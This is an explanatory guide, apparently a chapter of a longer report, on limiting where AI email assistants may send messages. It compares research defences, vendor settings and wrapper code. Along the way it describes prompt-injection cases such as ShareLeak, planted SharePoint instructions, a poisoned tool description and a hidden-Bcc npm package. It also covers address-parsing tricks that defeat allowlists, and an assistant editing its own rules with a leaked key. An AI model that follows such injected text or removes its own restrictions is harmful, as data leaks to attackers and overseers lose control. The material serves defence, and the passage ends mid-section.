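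Summers and colleagues tested Environment Steering with five open-weight models on AgentDojo's office tasks. On average, attack success fell by 23.7 percentage points and task completion rose by 12.7 points. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark that extends AgentDojo, the assistant using Qwen3 235B with Environment Steering completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. CaMeL and Progent also kept attack success low there, but assistants using them completed far fewer tasks.

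That comparison probably makes Environment Steering look better than it is. The researchers corrected a sample of its rules by hand and used them as examples for writing the rest. On AgentDyn, they also had a language model look for injections in the text, so the results there aren't due to the recipient rule alone.

In their tests on AgentDyn, task completion fell by 36.2 points when the software ended the task at the first blocked call. When it instead returned the rule the call had broken and where to find acceptable values, completion rose by 6.5 points compared with no defence. Attack success was close to zero either way. This finding should apply more widely, so a recipient check should return the reason for a refusal and let the assistant try again, as long as every new attempt goes through the same check.

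The researchers left out the leading closed models because attacks like AgentDojo's already failed against them every time. Those models may have learned to recognise the benchmark's style of attack, but Wu and colleagues showed with forged error notices that less familiar attacks can still work.

Sapien's evaluation avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the assistant. Tiffany and colleagues checked whether the rules would allow any series of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal in 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. They compared Sapien with a Conseca-style baseline, in which a model listed the allowed tools for each task but set no conditions on recipients or other fields.

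| Model | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |

The tool list does well here because many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. If the user never asked for an email, removing the send tool is enough to stop an attack that sends one. The team also tested Sapien on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, using attacks they wrote to misuse the tools each task requires. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the tool list blocked 32.4% of 212 attacks and Sapien blocked 64.6%. For an assistant that routinely sends email, these figures are a better guide than the AgentDojo results.

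On AgentDojo, 82.1% of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on the meaning of text, usually something the assistant wrote, such as the body of a message. A check on recipients can't detect these attacks. Attacks that aimed to make the assistant output a sentence made up 36% of all the misses, and they involve no tool call for Sapien to block.

Sapien's assistants completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than assistants without rules. Their average task took 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without rules. Most of the extra time went on writing the rules.

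### Checking who may already read the sources

Rules based on the request control who gets a message, but usually not what it contains. If Dana asks the assistant to email a summary of the quarterly report to her accountant, a prompt injection could make the assistant add everyone's salary, and the email would still go to the correct recipient. Sapien can use a language model to check whether the message is a faithful summary, but that model has to process the same untrusted text, so the injection may manipulate it too.

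The alternative is to track where the message's content came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result gets a label containing only the people on both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, build on FIDES and call the resulting rule for outgoing data "permitted flow". The software sends a message only if

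*T* ⊆ *P*(*d*₁) ∩ *P*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*d*ₙ)

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the sources that fed the message, *P*(*d*) is the set of people who may read source *d*, and *T* is the set of all recipients, including those in Cc and Bcc. In words, every recipient must be entitled to read every source.

Suppose Dana's assistant writes a message using two documents:

- **Quarterly report:** Dana, Lee and the accountant may read it.
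- **Salary file:** Dana, Lee and Priya, who runs human resources, may read it.

Only Dana and Lee are in both sets, so they are the only permitted recipients.

| Sources | Recipients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents | Lee | Sent |
| Both documents | The accountant | Blocked, because the accountant may not read the salary file |
| Both documents | Priya | Blocked, because she may not read the report |
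| Both documents | Lee, with the accountant in Bcc | Blocked |
| Report only | The accountant | Sent |

The rule doesn't require a list of approved addresses or a guess about what Dana intended. An injected instruction to send the salary file to an outside address fails because the attacker isn't one of the file's permitted readers.

The rule needs accurate permissions. If someone has shared the salary file with the whole company by mistake, the rule will allow the assistant to email it to anyone in the company. If a source has no label, someone has to decide who may read it before the assistant can use it.

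### Keeping the labels from blocking everything

A model's output can draw on anything it has read during the task, so the software has to count all of it as a source, even if none of the text appears in the message. Suppose Dana's assistant has read both documents and then opens an email from a customer, which only Dana and the customer may read. Dana is now the only permitted recipient, and the assistant can no longer send its summary to Lee.

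CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), deals with this by keeping outside content away from the model that plans the work. As Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, that model writes a program in a limited form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks untrusted inputs and allows or denies each action according to capabilities, which are permissions attached to the data. This stops an injection in an email from rewriting the program, but it also means the design can't handle requests such as "do the tasks in Alice's email", where the plan depends on what the assistant finds.

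FIDES is more flexible. When a tool returns data that would tighten the restrictions, the software stores it under a variable name and shows the planning model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task requires a particular detail, a second model with no tools can extract it in a fixed format. The planning model can also open the whole variable, but the tighter restrictions then apply to its later work.

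Kolluri and colleagues add an exception for deliberate disclosure. An outgoing message passes if it meets the permitted-readers rule, or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context and the fields that matter, such as the recipient, contain trusted values. Dana can therefore type an outside auditor's address and ask the assistant to send the salary file there, even though the auditor wasn't one of its permitted readers. If the assistant has already opened an untrusted email, the exception doesn't apply, and the software checks permitted readers as usual.

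Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when they enforced suitable policies. With the policy checks turned off, some attacks worked against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data from the planning model wasn't enough to stop them all. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, hiding the data led FIDES to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic assistant.

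These designs can complete fewer tasks in tests than an assistant with no defence. Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo for FIDES and CaMeL. They argue that the comparison is unfair because many real assistants ask a person to approve important actions, while the undefended assistant's score assumes that somebody would approve all of them. A fairer test counts how many approvals each design needs.

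Their own system, Prudentia, tells the planning model about the labels and rules in advance, so the model can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without user approvals, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but an injection in an approved email would then count as trusted.

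### Where each rule fails

The table compares three rules: Dana's allowlist, which includes Lee and the accountant; a rule that allows only recipients she has typed into her request; and the permitted-readers rule without its exception. Only Dana and Lee may read the supplier's contract.

| Situation | Allowlist | Recipient named in the request | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana asks for an inbox summary, and an injection has the assistant send the salary file to the accountant | Leak | Blocked | Blocked |
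| 2. Dana types a new supplier's address and asks the assistant to send the contract | False block | Sent | False block |
| 3. Dana asks the assistant to send the report to "whoever asked for it", who turns out to be Lee | Sent | False block | Sent |
| 4. Dana asks for a report summary to go to the accountant, and an injection adds salaries | Leak | Leak | Blocked |
| 5. Dana asks for a summary of Lee's latest email, which an attacker wrote from Lee's account, and an injection has the assistant send the salary file to Lee | Leak | Blocked | Leak |

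Requiring a message to pass both of the newer rules would stop all three attacks, but it would also block both legitimate messages. Kolluri and colleagues' version does better because it makes an exception for trusted requests. It allows the contract in situation 2 because the decision and the address came from Dana. In situation 4, the assistant has read untrusted text by the time it adds the salaries, so the exception doesn't apply and the software blocks the message. This version fails only in situation 5, where the attacker can read the mail of someone who is entitled to the file.

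None of the evaluations described here reports a test in which the attacker reads an allowed recipient's mail. Conseca's forwarding test comes closest, because the planted email named an address inside the company.

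## Where to enforce the rule

Some piece of software has to apply the rule, and it can do so at several points between the model and the recipient's mailbox. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to email a report to Lee:

1. The model reads its instructions, Dana's request and the report, then writes a tool call containing Lee's address.
2. On some platforms, a security service receives the planned call and allows or blocks it.
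3. The send tool's code runs. Developers can put a check around it, called a wrapper, which examines the recipients before anything leaves.
4. An email service accepts the message and may apply rules of its own.
5. The organisation's mail server applies its mail flow rules, which cover messages in transit whichever program sent them, and passes the message on to Lee's mailbox.

Steps 4 and 5 are often a single system, such as Microsoft's Exchange.

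| Where the rule sits | What it can see | Who can change it | How it fails | Can injected text get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The whole conversation, including the attacker's text | The assistant's builder | The model follows other text instead | Yes |
| Runtime check | The planned call, often with the chat history | A platform administrator | A late answer may count as approval | Not if it only compares addresses; possibly if a model judges the call |
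| Wrapper | The call's fields, the task and the thread | The developers | Other code sends mail without it | No |
| Email service's rules | The final recipients, but little about the task | Anyone with the right key or role | The rule's logic is wrong, or mail leaves through another service | No |
| Mail server | The sender, the headers and the envelope | A mail administrator | The assistant's mail looks like the user's, or takes another route | No |

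The entries in the last column hold only if the assistant can't edit the rule. An assistant that can run code and read the organisation's access keys might be able to edit it.

### Instructions to the model

A builder can write "only email colleagues" in the assistant's instructions. In Microsoft's invoice example, the instructions limit the assistant to invoices and basic finance questions, but Microsoft warns that text in an incoming email can still lead it to search for unrelated confidential information and send the results to an attacker. Such an instruction is worth keeping because it reduces accidental errors, but it can't be relied on as a restriction.

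### A wrapper around the send tool

This wrapper refuses any message unless every recipient is on an exact-address allowlist:

```
function guarded_send(message):
    refuse if message has fields other than
        to, cc, bcc, subject, body, attachments
    refuse if to, cc and bcc are all empty

    approved = {to: [], cc: [], bcc: []}
    for field in [to, cc, bcc]:
        for address in message[field]:
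            entry = ALLOWLIST.find(lowercase(trim(address)))
            refuse if entry is missing
            approved[field].add(entry)

    email_service.send(approved, message.subject,
                       message.body, message.attachments)

# "refuse" ends the function without sending and returns the reason.
# Any error before the send, such as an unreadable list, also refuses.
```

The wrapper looks up the whole address in the list, then sends to the stored copy instead of the text the model wrote. It also rejects unexpected fields, since some email services accept extra headers or a second way of naming recipients.

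A wrapper is the natural place for the task-based rules described above, because the application has access to the user's request and the thread the assistant is answering. The wrapper covers only mail that goes through it, so it should hold the email service's access key, and the assistant should have no other way to reach that service.

For ordinary mailboxes connected through Nylas, the developer must write this check. Nylas stores no per-mailbox recipient policy, so its service sends whatever the application submits. The dry-run mode in its sample code, which sends nothing, returns only the To addresses. A reviewer who relied on that output would miss a stranger in Cc or Bcc, so the log should record all three fields.

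### The email service's own rules

In April 2026, Nylas also launched Agent Accounts, mailboxes that belong to an assistant instead of a person. Nylas can apply recipient rules to these accounts on its own servers. According to Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts*, the rules check To, Cc, Bcc and the envelope, and a blocked message never leaves Nylas. If a fault stops Nylas from evaluating a blocking rule, Nylas refuses the message and sends the application an error with an instruction to try again later. It also logs each decision with the recipients it considered.

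These rules work well as a blocklist, but an allowlist is harder to build. An administrator has to write a rule that blocks mail when the recipient's domain "is not" an approved one, and Nylas treats "is not" as true only when no recipient matches. One approved recipient can therefore keep the rule from blocking a message, even if the other recipients are not approved.

The guide by Barraclough, in *Agent Rules and Policies*, a Nylas product manager, contains a sample allowlist for trusted.com and internal.org. It blocks a message if *any* of its "is not" conditions is true. An administrator could instead require *all* of them to be true. Going by Nylas' definition, the two versions would behave as follows:

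| Recipients | Blocks if any condition is true | Blocks if all conditions are true |
|---|---|---|
| One person at trusted.com | False block | Sent |
| One person at each approved domain | Sent | Sent |
| An attacker | Blocked | Blocked |
| One person at trusted.com and an attacker | Blocked | Leak |
| One person at each approved domain and an attacker | Leak | Leak |

Neither version is safe for messages with several recipients, but the "all" version works if the wrapper permits only one recipient per message. Otherwise, the allowlist belongs in the application's code, an alternative that Nylas' *Agent Account Rules and Lists API Cookbook* gives. An administrator who uses the server-side version should send one test message to both an approved and an unapproved address.

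Nylas' documentation is also inconsistent about which accounts an outbound rule covers. According to its rule reference, a rule applies to the accounts in a particular workspace (a group of Agent Accounts), but according to its guide to account policies, it applies across the whole application. Testing a rule from an account in each workspace would show which is correct.

Two other details could undo a rule without anyone noticing. If someone deletes a list of blocked domains, the rules that refer to it stop matching those domains. Nylas' examples also use the same access key to send mail and edit rules, so an assistant that obtained the key could remove its own restrictions. An Agent Account can also have a password for ordinary mail programs (Nylas, 2026). Mail sent that way doesn't pass through the application's wrapper, so the administrator should leave the password unset unless someone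 needs it.

Amazon SES, a service for sending email from software, has a condition that handles mixed messages properly. This is the central part of a sample policy in AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES*:

```
"Condition": {
  "ForAllValues:StringLike": {
    "ses:Recipients": ["*@example.com"]
  }
}
```

The condition covers To, Cc and Bcc, and "ForAllValues" requires every address to match. Matching is case sensitive, so the policy would refuse a message to Lee@Example.com. This is only a nuisance in an allowlist, but in a blocklist a difference in capitalization would let a message through.

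AWS permits an action if any policy attached to the program allows it and none forbids it, so a leftover policy that grants full access to SES would make the restriction ineffective. The developer guide lists the recipient condition only for SES's two basic sending functions, while AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SES* also lists it for templated and bulk mail. It is safest to allow only the functions the assistant needs. Unlike the Nylas key, a credential that can only send mail can't change its own policy.

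### Checking a Copilot Studio call before it runs

Builders on Copilot Studio often use ready-made email actions, so they may have no code of their own to wrap. Copilot Studio can instead request a decision from an outside service before it runs a tool. That service can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or software the organisation writes.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio sends the service the tool and the values in its fields, the user's message, recent chat, earlier tools' outputs and the model's reason for choosing the tool. In Microsoft's example, an assistant plans an email with a customer in the To field and a hostile address in the Bcc field. The service returns an instruction to block the call and gives the Bcc address as the reason.

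Microsoft says Defender evaluates the intent and destination of each action. In one of its scenarios, an employee plants instructions in a SharePoint document. The assistant follows them, reads a sensitive file that the employee can't open, and tries to email its contents to an outside domain. Defender flags the attempt as suspicious and blocks it before the email tool runs. The user sees a notice, and the security team gets an alert.

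This relies on detection rather than a fixed recipient rule. Microsoft gives no figures for how often Defender catches such calls, and Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged ShareLeak but didn't stop it. An organisation that wants a definite limit can write a service that checks every recipient against an allowlist, much as the wrapper does. That service should ignore the chat history, which may contain an attacker's text.

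Setting up Defender takes two administrators. In the Defender portal, the security administrator opens System > Settings > Security for AI and copies the address of Defender's service. The Power Platform administrator then follows these steps from Microsoft:

1. Register an application in Microsoft Entra, the company's identity system, so that Copilot Studio can authenticate to the service.
2. In the Power Platform admin center, open Security > Threat detection > Additional threat detection, choose the environment and select Set up.
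3. Allow Copilot Studio to share data with the provider, then enter the application's ID and the service's address.
4. Under "Set error behavior", change the default from "Allow the agent to respond" to "Block the query".
5. Save, and give the application's ID to the security administrator to enter in Defender.

The error setting matters because Copilot Studio waits only one second for an answer. Microsoft offers a "Block the query" option for late answers, but a note on the same page and Microsoft's developer documentation both say the tool will run if no answer arrives in time. An organisation with its own checking service can find out what happens by delaying the answer to a harmless test call.

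The check has other gaps. Copilot Studio skips it for "classic" assistants, which don't let a model plan the steps. If nobody has connected Defender's Microsoft 365 connector, Defender still blocks calls but shows no alerts, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. Copilot Studio also accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole call, so a checking service can't remove one bad recipient and let the rest through. If an administrator sets a CrowdStrike rule to alter a call's content, CrowdStrike's product only reports the problem and allows the call, according to the company's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*.

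### Rules at the mail server

A mail server can check the message just before it goes out, including any recipients that a program added along the way. But it usually has no information about Dana's request, and if the assistant sends from her mailbox, the server may not be able to distinguish the assistant's mail from hers.

For some automated mail, Microsoft solves this with a header. Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* describes how Power Automate and Power Apps, its tools for building automated tasks and simple applications, label mail that they send through the Outlook connector. The x-ms-mail-application header names the product, and a second header, x-ms-mail-operation-type, records whether the message is a send, a reply or a forward. An administrator can then create this rule in the Exchange admin center:

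- **Apply if:** the recipient is outside the organisation and x-ms-mail-application contains "Microsoft Power Automate".
- **Do:** reject the message, or send it to quarantine.
- **Except if:** the header contains the ID of an approved workflow, or the sender is an approved address.

Microsoft's example also requires the operation to be "Send" or "Forward", so it would let replies through. The version in Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* omits that condition and blocks sends, forwards and replies. One reader of that article found that the rejection notices created a mail loop, so they switched to quarantining the messages.

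Exemptions need care because exempting a workflow lets it write to anyone outside the organisation. Exchange applies each exception separately, so if an administrator exempts one workflow and the accountant's address, that workflow can write to any outsider and every workflow can write to the accountant.

Microsoft documents the header for Power Automate and Power Apps but not for Copilot Studio, so an administrator should have each assistant send a message to an outside test mailbox and check the message's headers before relying on the rule. The rule can't catch mail that leaves through Gmail or another service. It doesn't work in GCC High and DoD, two Microsoft clouds for US government work, because Microsoft doesn't use these headers there.

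Google's equivalent is a setting called Restrict delivery, which applies to every account in an organisational unit, a group of users that an administrator configures together. Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* gives the steps:

1. In the Admin console, open Apps > Google Workspace > Gmail > Compliance and select the organisational unit.
2. Find Restrict delivery and click Configure.
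3. Choose or create a list of allowed addresses and domains.
4. Write a rejection notice, which senders will receive when Gmail blocks a message.
5. Tick "Bypass this setting for internal messages" if the accounts may write to anyone in the organisation, then save.

Changes can take up to 24 hours to apply. The bypass also covers the organisation's parent domains and subdomains, so an administrator who wants an exact internal list should leave it off. Google warns that people who can post to Google Groups may be able to get around the setting.

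The Restrict delivery setting also limits incoming mail, so it is unsuitable for an assistant that answers the public, but it keeps strangers from emailing prompt injections to an assistant that only works with known people. If the setting covered Dana's own account, she couldn't exchange mail with new customers. The setting works best when the assistant has its own account in a separate organisational unit.

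### When two programs read an address differently

The comment trick that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire described is only one way to make two programs interpret the same address differently. Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, found many more in 2024. Besides comments, the email standards permit quoted text and several encodings, and some mail servers still support routing notations from before the modern internet. His *Splitting the email atom* describes addresses ending in "@example.com" whose mail was sent to a different domain by particular versions of the mail servers Sendmail and Postfix. A check that treats whatever follows the last @ sign as the domain, as the Nylas sample does, would approve them.

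Heyes used related tricks to verify addresses at microsoft.com and mozilla.com on GitHub without owning them, and to get past domain restrictions on Zendesk and GitLab. All three services had fixed the flaws by 9 May 2024. His attacks mostly concerned websites that infer who someone is from their email domain, but a domain allowlist for outgoing mail also depends on reading the domain correctly.

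Heyes' work prompted others to examine Nodemailer, a popular library for sending email from JavaScript programs. *Email Parser Discrepancy in Nodemailer* (xclow3n, 2024) described two flaws in how Nodemailer read addresses, and later advisories added more. Docker Scout's *GHSA-wmmp-3585-3rmp* describes an attack that puts an invisible character into an approved domain. Standard software drops the character and reads the approved name, while Nodemailer kept it and delivered to a different domain. The practical danger was limited because the .com registry doesn't allow names containing that character.

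Another flaw had no such obstacle. Docker Scout's *GHSA-cc9r-2j5m-2m83* describes how Nodemailer removed a comment from the middle of a domain and joined the text on either side, producing a domain that an attacker could register. Some strict parsers read only the approved part. Applications that checked addresses with Nodemailer's own parser were not affected, because they checked the same domain that Nodemailer delivered to. Nodemailer 9.1.0 fixes both flaws.

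An exact-address allowlist avoids most of this trouble. A strangely written address doesn't match any entry, and when an address does match, the wrapper above passes the stored entry to the mail library instead of the model's text. A domain allowlist has no stored address to pass, so it should accept only plain addresses made of ordinary letters, digits and a few common symbols, and read them with the same parser that the mail library uses.

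### When a program adds a recipient after the check

Reading the address correctly doesn't help if another program changes the message later. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a package called postmark-mcp was stealing email. The package was an MCP server, a program that supplies tools to assistants, and let them send mail through the email service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's real code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the Bcc field of every message.

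Postmark confirmed the hidden Bcc and said it had no involvement with the package. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and guessed from this that 300 organisations were using the package. The developer later deleted it from npm, but that did not protect people who had already installed it.

The attack needed no injection, and the model had no sign that anything was wrong. It wrote a tool call with the correct recipient, and the package added the thief's address afterwards. A wrapper or runtime check that examined the call would have approved it. The organisation's own mail server would also have missed the extra address, because the package sent messages directly to Postmark. Only a check on the recipients Postmark received could have caught it.

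Developers can reduce this risk by having the wrapper call the email service directly, without a third-party package. If they need a package, they should pin its version and review each update before installing it.

### Which two layers to combine

The best combination is a wrapper with an exact-address allowlist and a broader rule at the service that delivers the mail. Nylas also recommends using both layers for its Agent Accounts. They are worth combining because they fail in different situations:

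| What goes wrong | Wrapper | Rule at the delivering service |
|---|---|---|
| An injection supplies an unapproved address | Stops it | Stops it |
| An injection picks an approved address that the task doesn't need | Stops it if the wrapper also checks the task | Lets it through |
| A package adds an outside Bcc after the check | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Other code sends mail without using the wrapper | Lets it through | Stops it if the code uses the same service |
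| The service's allowlist mishandles a message with several recipients | Stops it | Lets it through |
| The attacker can read mail at an approved address | Lets it through | Lets it through |

Different people should control the two layers, with separate credentials, so that one mistake or one stolen key doesn't remove both. In Copilot Studio, a runtime check that compares addresses can replace the wrapper, as long as a test shows that it blocks calls when no answer arrives.

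For Dana's company, this means giving her assistant its own mailbox. The wrapper enforces her exact-address allowlist. An Exchange rule then blocks mail from that mailbox to anyone outside the company except the accountant. The administrator tests the rule with a message addressed to both the accountant and a stranger.

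## What vendors let administrators restrict

Dana's company can put a wrapper around her assistant's send tool because it runs the assistant itself. Many organisations buy a finished assistant instead, and their administrators can use only the settings that the vendor provides. Most of these settings turn off sending, require a person to approve each message or scan its content, regardless of the recipient.

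As of December 2026, Google and OpenAI document settings that check who will receive a message. Google's setting allows only internal recipients, and OpenAI's allows only recipients at approved domains. Microsoft documents no recipient limit in its data policies for Copilot Studio and added none when Copilot Chat became able to send email. Anthropic documents none for Claude's connectors.

### Google Workspace Studio

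Google Workspace Studio lets users build automated "flows" without writing code. For example, when a spreadsheet changes, a flow might use Google's Gemini model to summarize the change and then email the summary to a team. Until August 2026, a flow could draft an email but not send it. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced steps that send messages and share data with other people, along with new administrator settings. The settings began rolling out on 17 August and the steps on 20 August.

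One of the new settings makes a flow wait for its owner's approval before it shares anything outside the organisation. Google's *Require approval for flows* gives its location as Apps > Google Workspace > Workspace Studio in the Admin console, under Approvals. The administrator has three options for steps that share data externally:

- **Always:** The user must approve each step by hand.
- **Let user decide:** This currently does the same as Always. Google plans to change it so that users can also approve a step permanently.
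- **Never:** The step runs without approval.

"Let user decide" is the default, so organisations that leave the setting as it is will have weaker protection when Google makes the change. If a user permanently approves a step whose recipient the model fills in, an attacker who hijacks a later run won't need the user's approval for that step. Administrators can keep the present behaviour by selecting "Always" now.

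Custom steps and third-party connectors have their own approval settings, which both default to Never. Google says this is because both features are off by default. An administrator who turns on either feature should check its approval setting at the same time.

Approval, like a drafts-only rule, works only if the user reads the recipient line. Google's DLP for Studio can block a message without asking anyone. An administrator writes a rule that specifies the data involved, the people who will see the result and whether to block the step, require approval or only log the event. If several similar rules apply, DLP applies the strictest action.

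Google gives a sample rule that stops a flow whenever it would share any data externally:

- **Content:** any data, from any app, in the step's sources or its inputs.
- **Audience:** "Block sharing with external users and agents".
- **Action:** "Block Studio flows".

This is an internal-only rule. Google lists only one other audience condition, which blocks sharing with everyone, including the flow's creator. Neither condition lets the administrator list approved outsiders, so the sample rule would stop Dana's flow from writing to her accountant. The administrator could change the action to "Require user approval", but then Dana would have to catch any message to an attacker herself.

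Studio's DLP treats a recipient as internal if they belong to the same Google Workspace customer account. Gmail's DLP may also use trusted domains and domain aliases. If Dana's company owns a subsidiary with a separate Workspace account, Studio will count the subsidiary's staff as external even if their domain is trusted in Gmail. A contractor with an account at Dana's company should count as internal.

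Google's documentation works through a flow that emails a group with an outside member:

1. The flow watches a need-to-know spreadsheet for changes.
2. When a row changes, the flow gives Gemini a harmless value from that row and asks it to draft an email.
3. The flow sends the email to a group that includes someone outside the organisation.

The result depends on what the rule checks:

| The rule blocks a step if | What happens |
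|---|---|
| Its inputs are sensitive | The whole group gets the email, including the outsider |
| Its sources or its inputs are sensitive | The run stops at step 2, before Gemini writes anything |
| Its inputs are sensitive, or its audience is external | The run stops at step 3, before the email goes out |

A check on sources stops this flow, but it would also stop a version that wrote only to colleagues, because the spreadsheet is sensitive either way. Google warns that such checks can be too strict. For example, if an email contains sensitive data, a step that uses only the sender's address will still trigger the rule.

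Only the audience check responds to an outsider in the group. It evidently checks the group's members instead of relying on the group's internal address, which makes it better than simply comparing domains. But Google says that when Drive shares a file with a group that has external members, Studio's DLP might not recognise the sharing as external. The rule may therefore stop an email to a group but miss a file shared with the same people, so administrators should test both.

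Rules that detect sensitive content have gaps that an attacker could exploit. Studio's DLP doesn't scan sources that Gemini finds on its own, and the text Gemini writes doesn't inherit its sources' classification labels. An injection could make Gemini find a confidential file and summarize it in an email, and a rule based on the "confidential" label might miss that email. The internal-only rule doesn't have this gap because it applies to any data.

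Other controls limit what a hijacked flow could send. Quinney (2026) explains in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* that each flow gets only the permissions its task needs, so a flow that only sends Gmail can't read Drive. Google applies this only to newly created flows so far. Gemini DLP rules can keep Gemini from reading chosen Drive files, such as those labelled "Financial". Administrators can also disable webhooks, which send data straight to a web address, and particular kinds of steps.

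The Business editions include the approval setting but not Studio's DLP, so an organisation on Business Plus can make users approve external sharing but can't use the internal-only rule.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft added email sending to Copilot Chat, the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot, in a rollout planned for May and June 2026. When a user asks for an email, Copilot opens an Outlook form inside the chat, where the user can edit the text, change the recipients and send the message. According to Microsoft (2026), the feature is on by default for desktop users with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and an Exchange Online mailbox. Microsoft added no new administrator controls for it, but existing Outlook and Exchange policies, including data loss prevention (DLP), still apply. According to a later Microsoft notice (2026), Copilot only drafts the email on phones, and the user opens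 Outlook to send it.

The user therefore presses Send on each of these messages. If an injection puts an attacker's address in the form, the user may notice it, but the feature doesn't check the address.

Microsoft documents an identifying header only for messages sent through Power Automate and Power Apps, not for Copilot's. Without one, a mail flow rule that stops Copilot from emailing outsiders could also stop the user from emailing them.

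Microsoft lets administrators restrict what Copilot reads. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from summarizing, citing or otherwise using email from outside the organisation. According to Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, the rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's accepted domains and doesn't inspect the email's text. Accepted domains are those the organisation has registered with Exchange as its own.

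This rule stops a stranger from reaching Copilot just by sending an email, which is the easiest route for an injection. It is a serious drawback for anyone who uses Copilot to deal with customers, because Copilot can't help with customers' messages at all. The rule also doesn't restrict where Copilot sends its own messages, and an injection could still arrive in a shared document or from a colleague's hijacked account.

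### Copilot Studio

Administrators control Copilot Studio assistants mainly through data policies. These assistants reach other services through connectors, such as those for SharePoint and Outlook, and a data policy puts each connector into one of three groups: Business, Non-business or Blocked. An assistant can't use a blocked connector or combine connectors from different groups. Microsoft has enforced these policies for every customer since early 2025 and no longer allows exemptions for individual assistants.

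ShareLeak used the SharePoint and Outlook connectors. An administrator could have prevented the assistant from using both by putting them in different groups in a data policy. That would also have prevented it from emailing SharePoint data to a colleague, because a data policy has no condition for the recipient. Data policies do support allowlists of web addresses for HTTP requests, but these don't limit email.

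Administrators can also use a data policy to block event triggers, so that an incoming email or form can't start an assistant while nobody is watching. They do this by blocking the Microsoft Copilot Studio connector. Doing so also prevents builders from running automated evaluations with a signed-in account.

For some connectors, an administrator can block sending and leave reading available. Microsoft's *Connector action control* gives the first steps, and an older version from Microsoft covers the rest:

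1. In the Power Platform admin center, open Security > Data and privacy > Data policy.
2. Edit a policy and go to its list of prebuilt connectors.
3. Choose the connector, then Configure connector > Connector actions.
4. Deny each action that sends, replies or forwards.
5. Set the default for new actions to block, so that a future sending action doesn't become available automatically.

This option doesn't exist for custom connectors or for connectors that Microsoft doesn't allow administrators to block, so an administrator should check whether the Outlook connector offers it before planning around it. Microsoft also has a newer kind of policy that, according to the IT company itelio, blocks every certified connector and action until an administrator allows it. The platform checks this allowlist both when someone builds an assistant and when the assistant runs. The list covers actions rather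 than recipients, so an assistant with permission to send email can still send it to anyone.

In June 2026, Microsoft published guidance on assistants that can act as well as read. Its example is a finance assistant in Copilot Studio that looks up suppliers in a database, emails them through Outlook and uses an outside company's tool to check bank details. An attacker changes the description that the model uses to call the tool, inserting an instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the assistant sends the summary to the outside tool, which forwards it to the attacker.

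An email restriction would not have prevented this leak because the data left through the bank-details tool. Microsoft recommends approving each outside tool provider and turning on only the tools an assistant needs. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions such as external sharing, and using Purview, its data protection product, to inspect the fields of each tool call for sensitive data. The guidance doesn't mention an allowlist of recipients. The outside checking service described earlier is still the better way to set a fixed limit on ready-made email actions, provided that it compares addresses.

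### ChatGPT

ChatGPT connects to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Slack through what OpenAI calls apps. Administrators can set action controls, which determine what an app can do, and permissions, which determine when ChatGPT has to ask the user first.

ChatGPT's action controls divide an app's functions into read actions and write actions, and sending an email is a write action. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that an administrator can leave individual actions off and choose whether to enable actions that OpenAI adds later. An administrator who has turned off sending can keep new write actions off too by selecting "Only enable new read actions" or "Disable new actions". Some apps don't offer these controls, and an administrator can only allow or disable the whole app. On ChatGPT Business, apps are on by default. On Enterprise and Edu,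 new workspaces start with a selected set of apps on, and new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them.

Permissions are less strict than they may seem. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four:

| Permission | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks before it reads or changes anything |
| Allow read actions | Reads freely and asks before it makes changes |
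| Allow low-risk actions | Does low-risk things without asking; may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | Does anything the app supports without asking |

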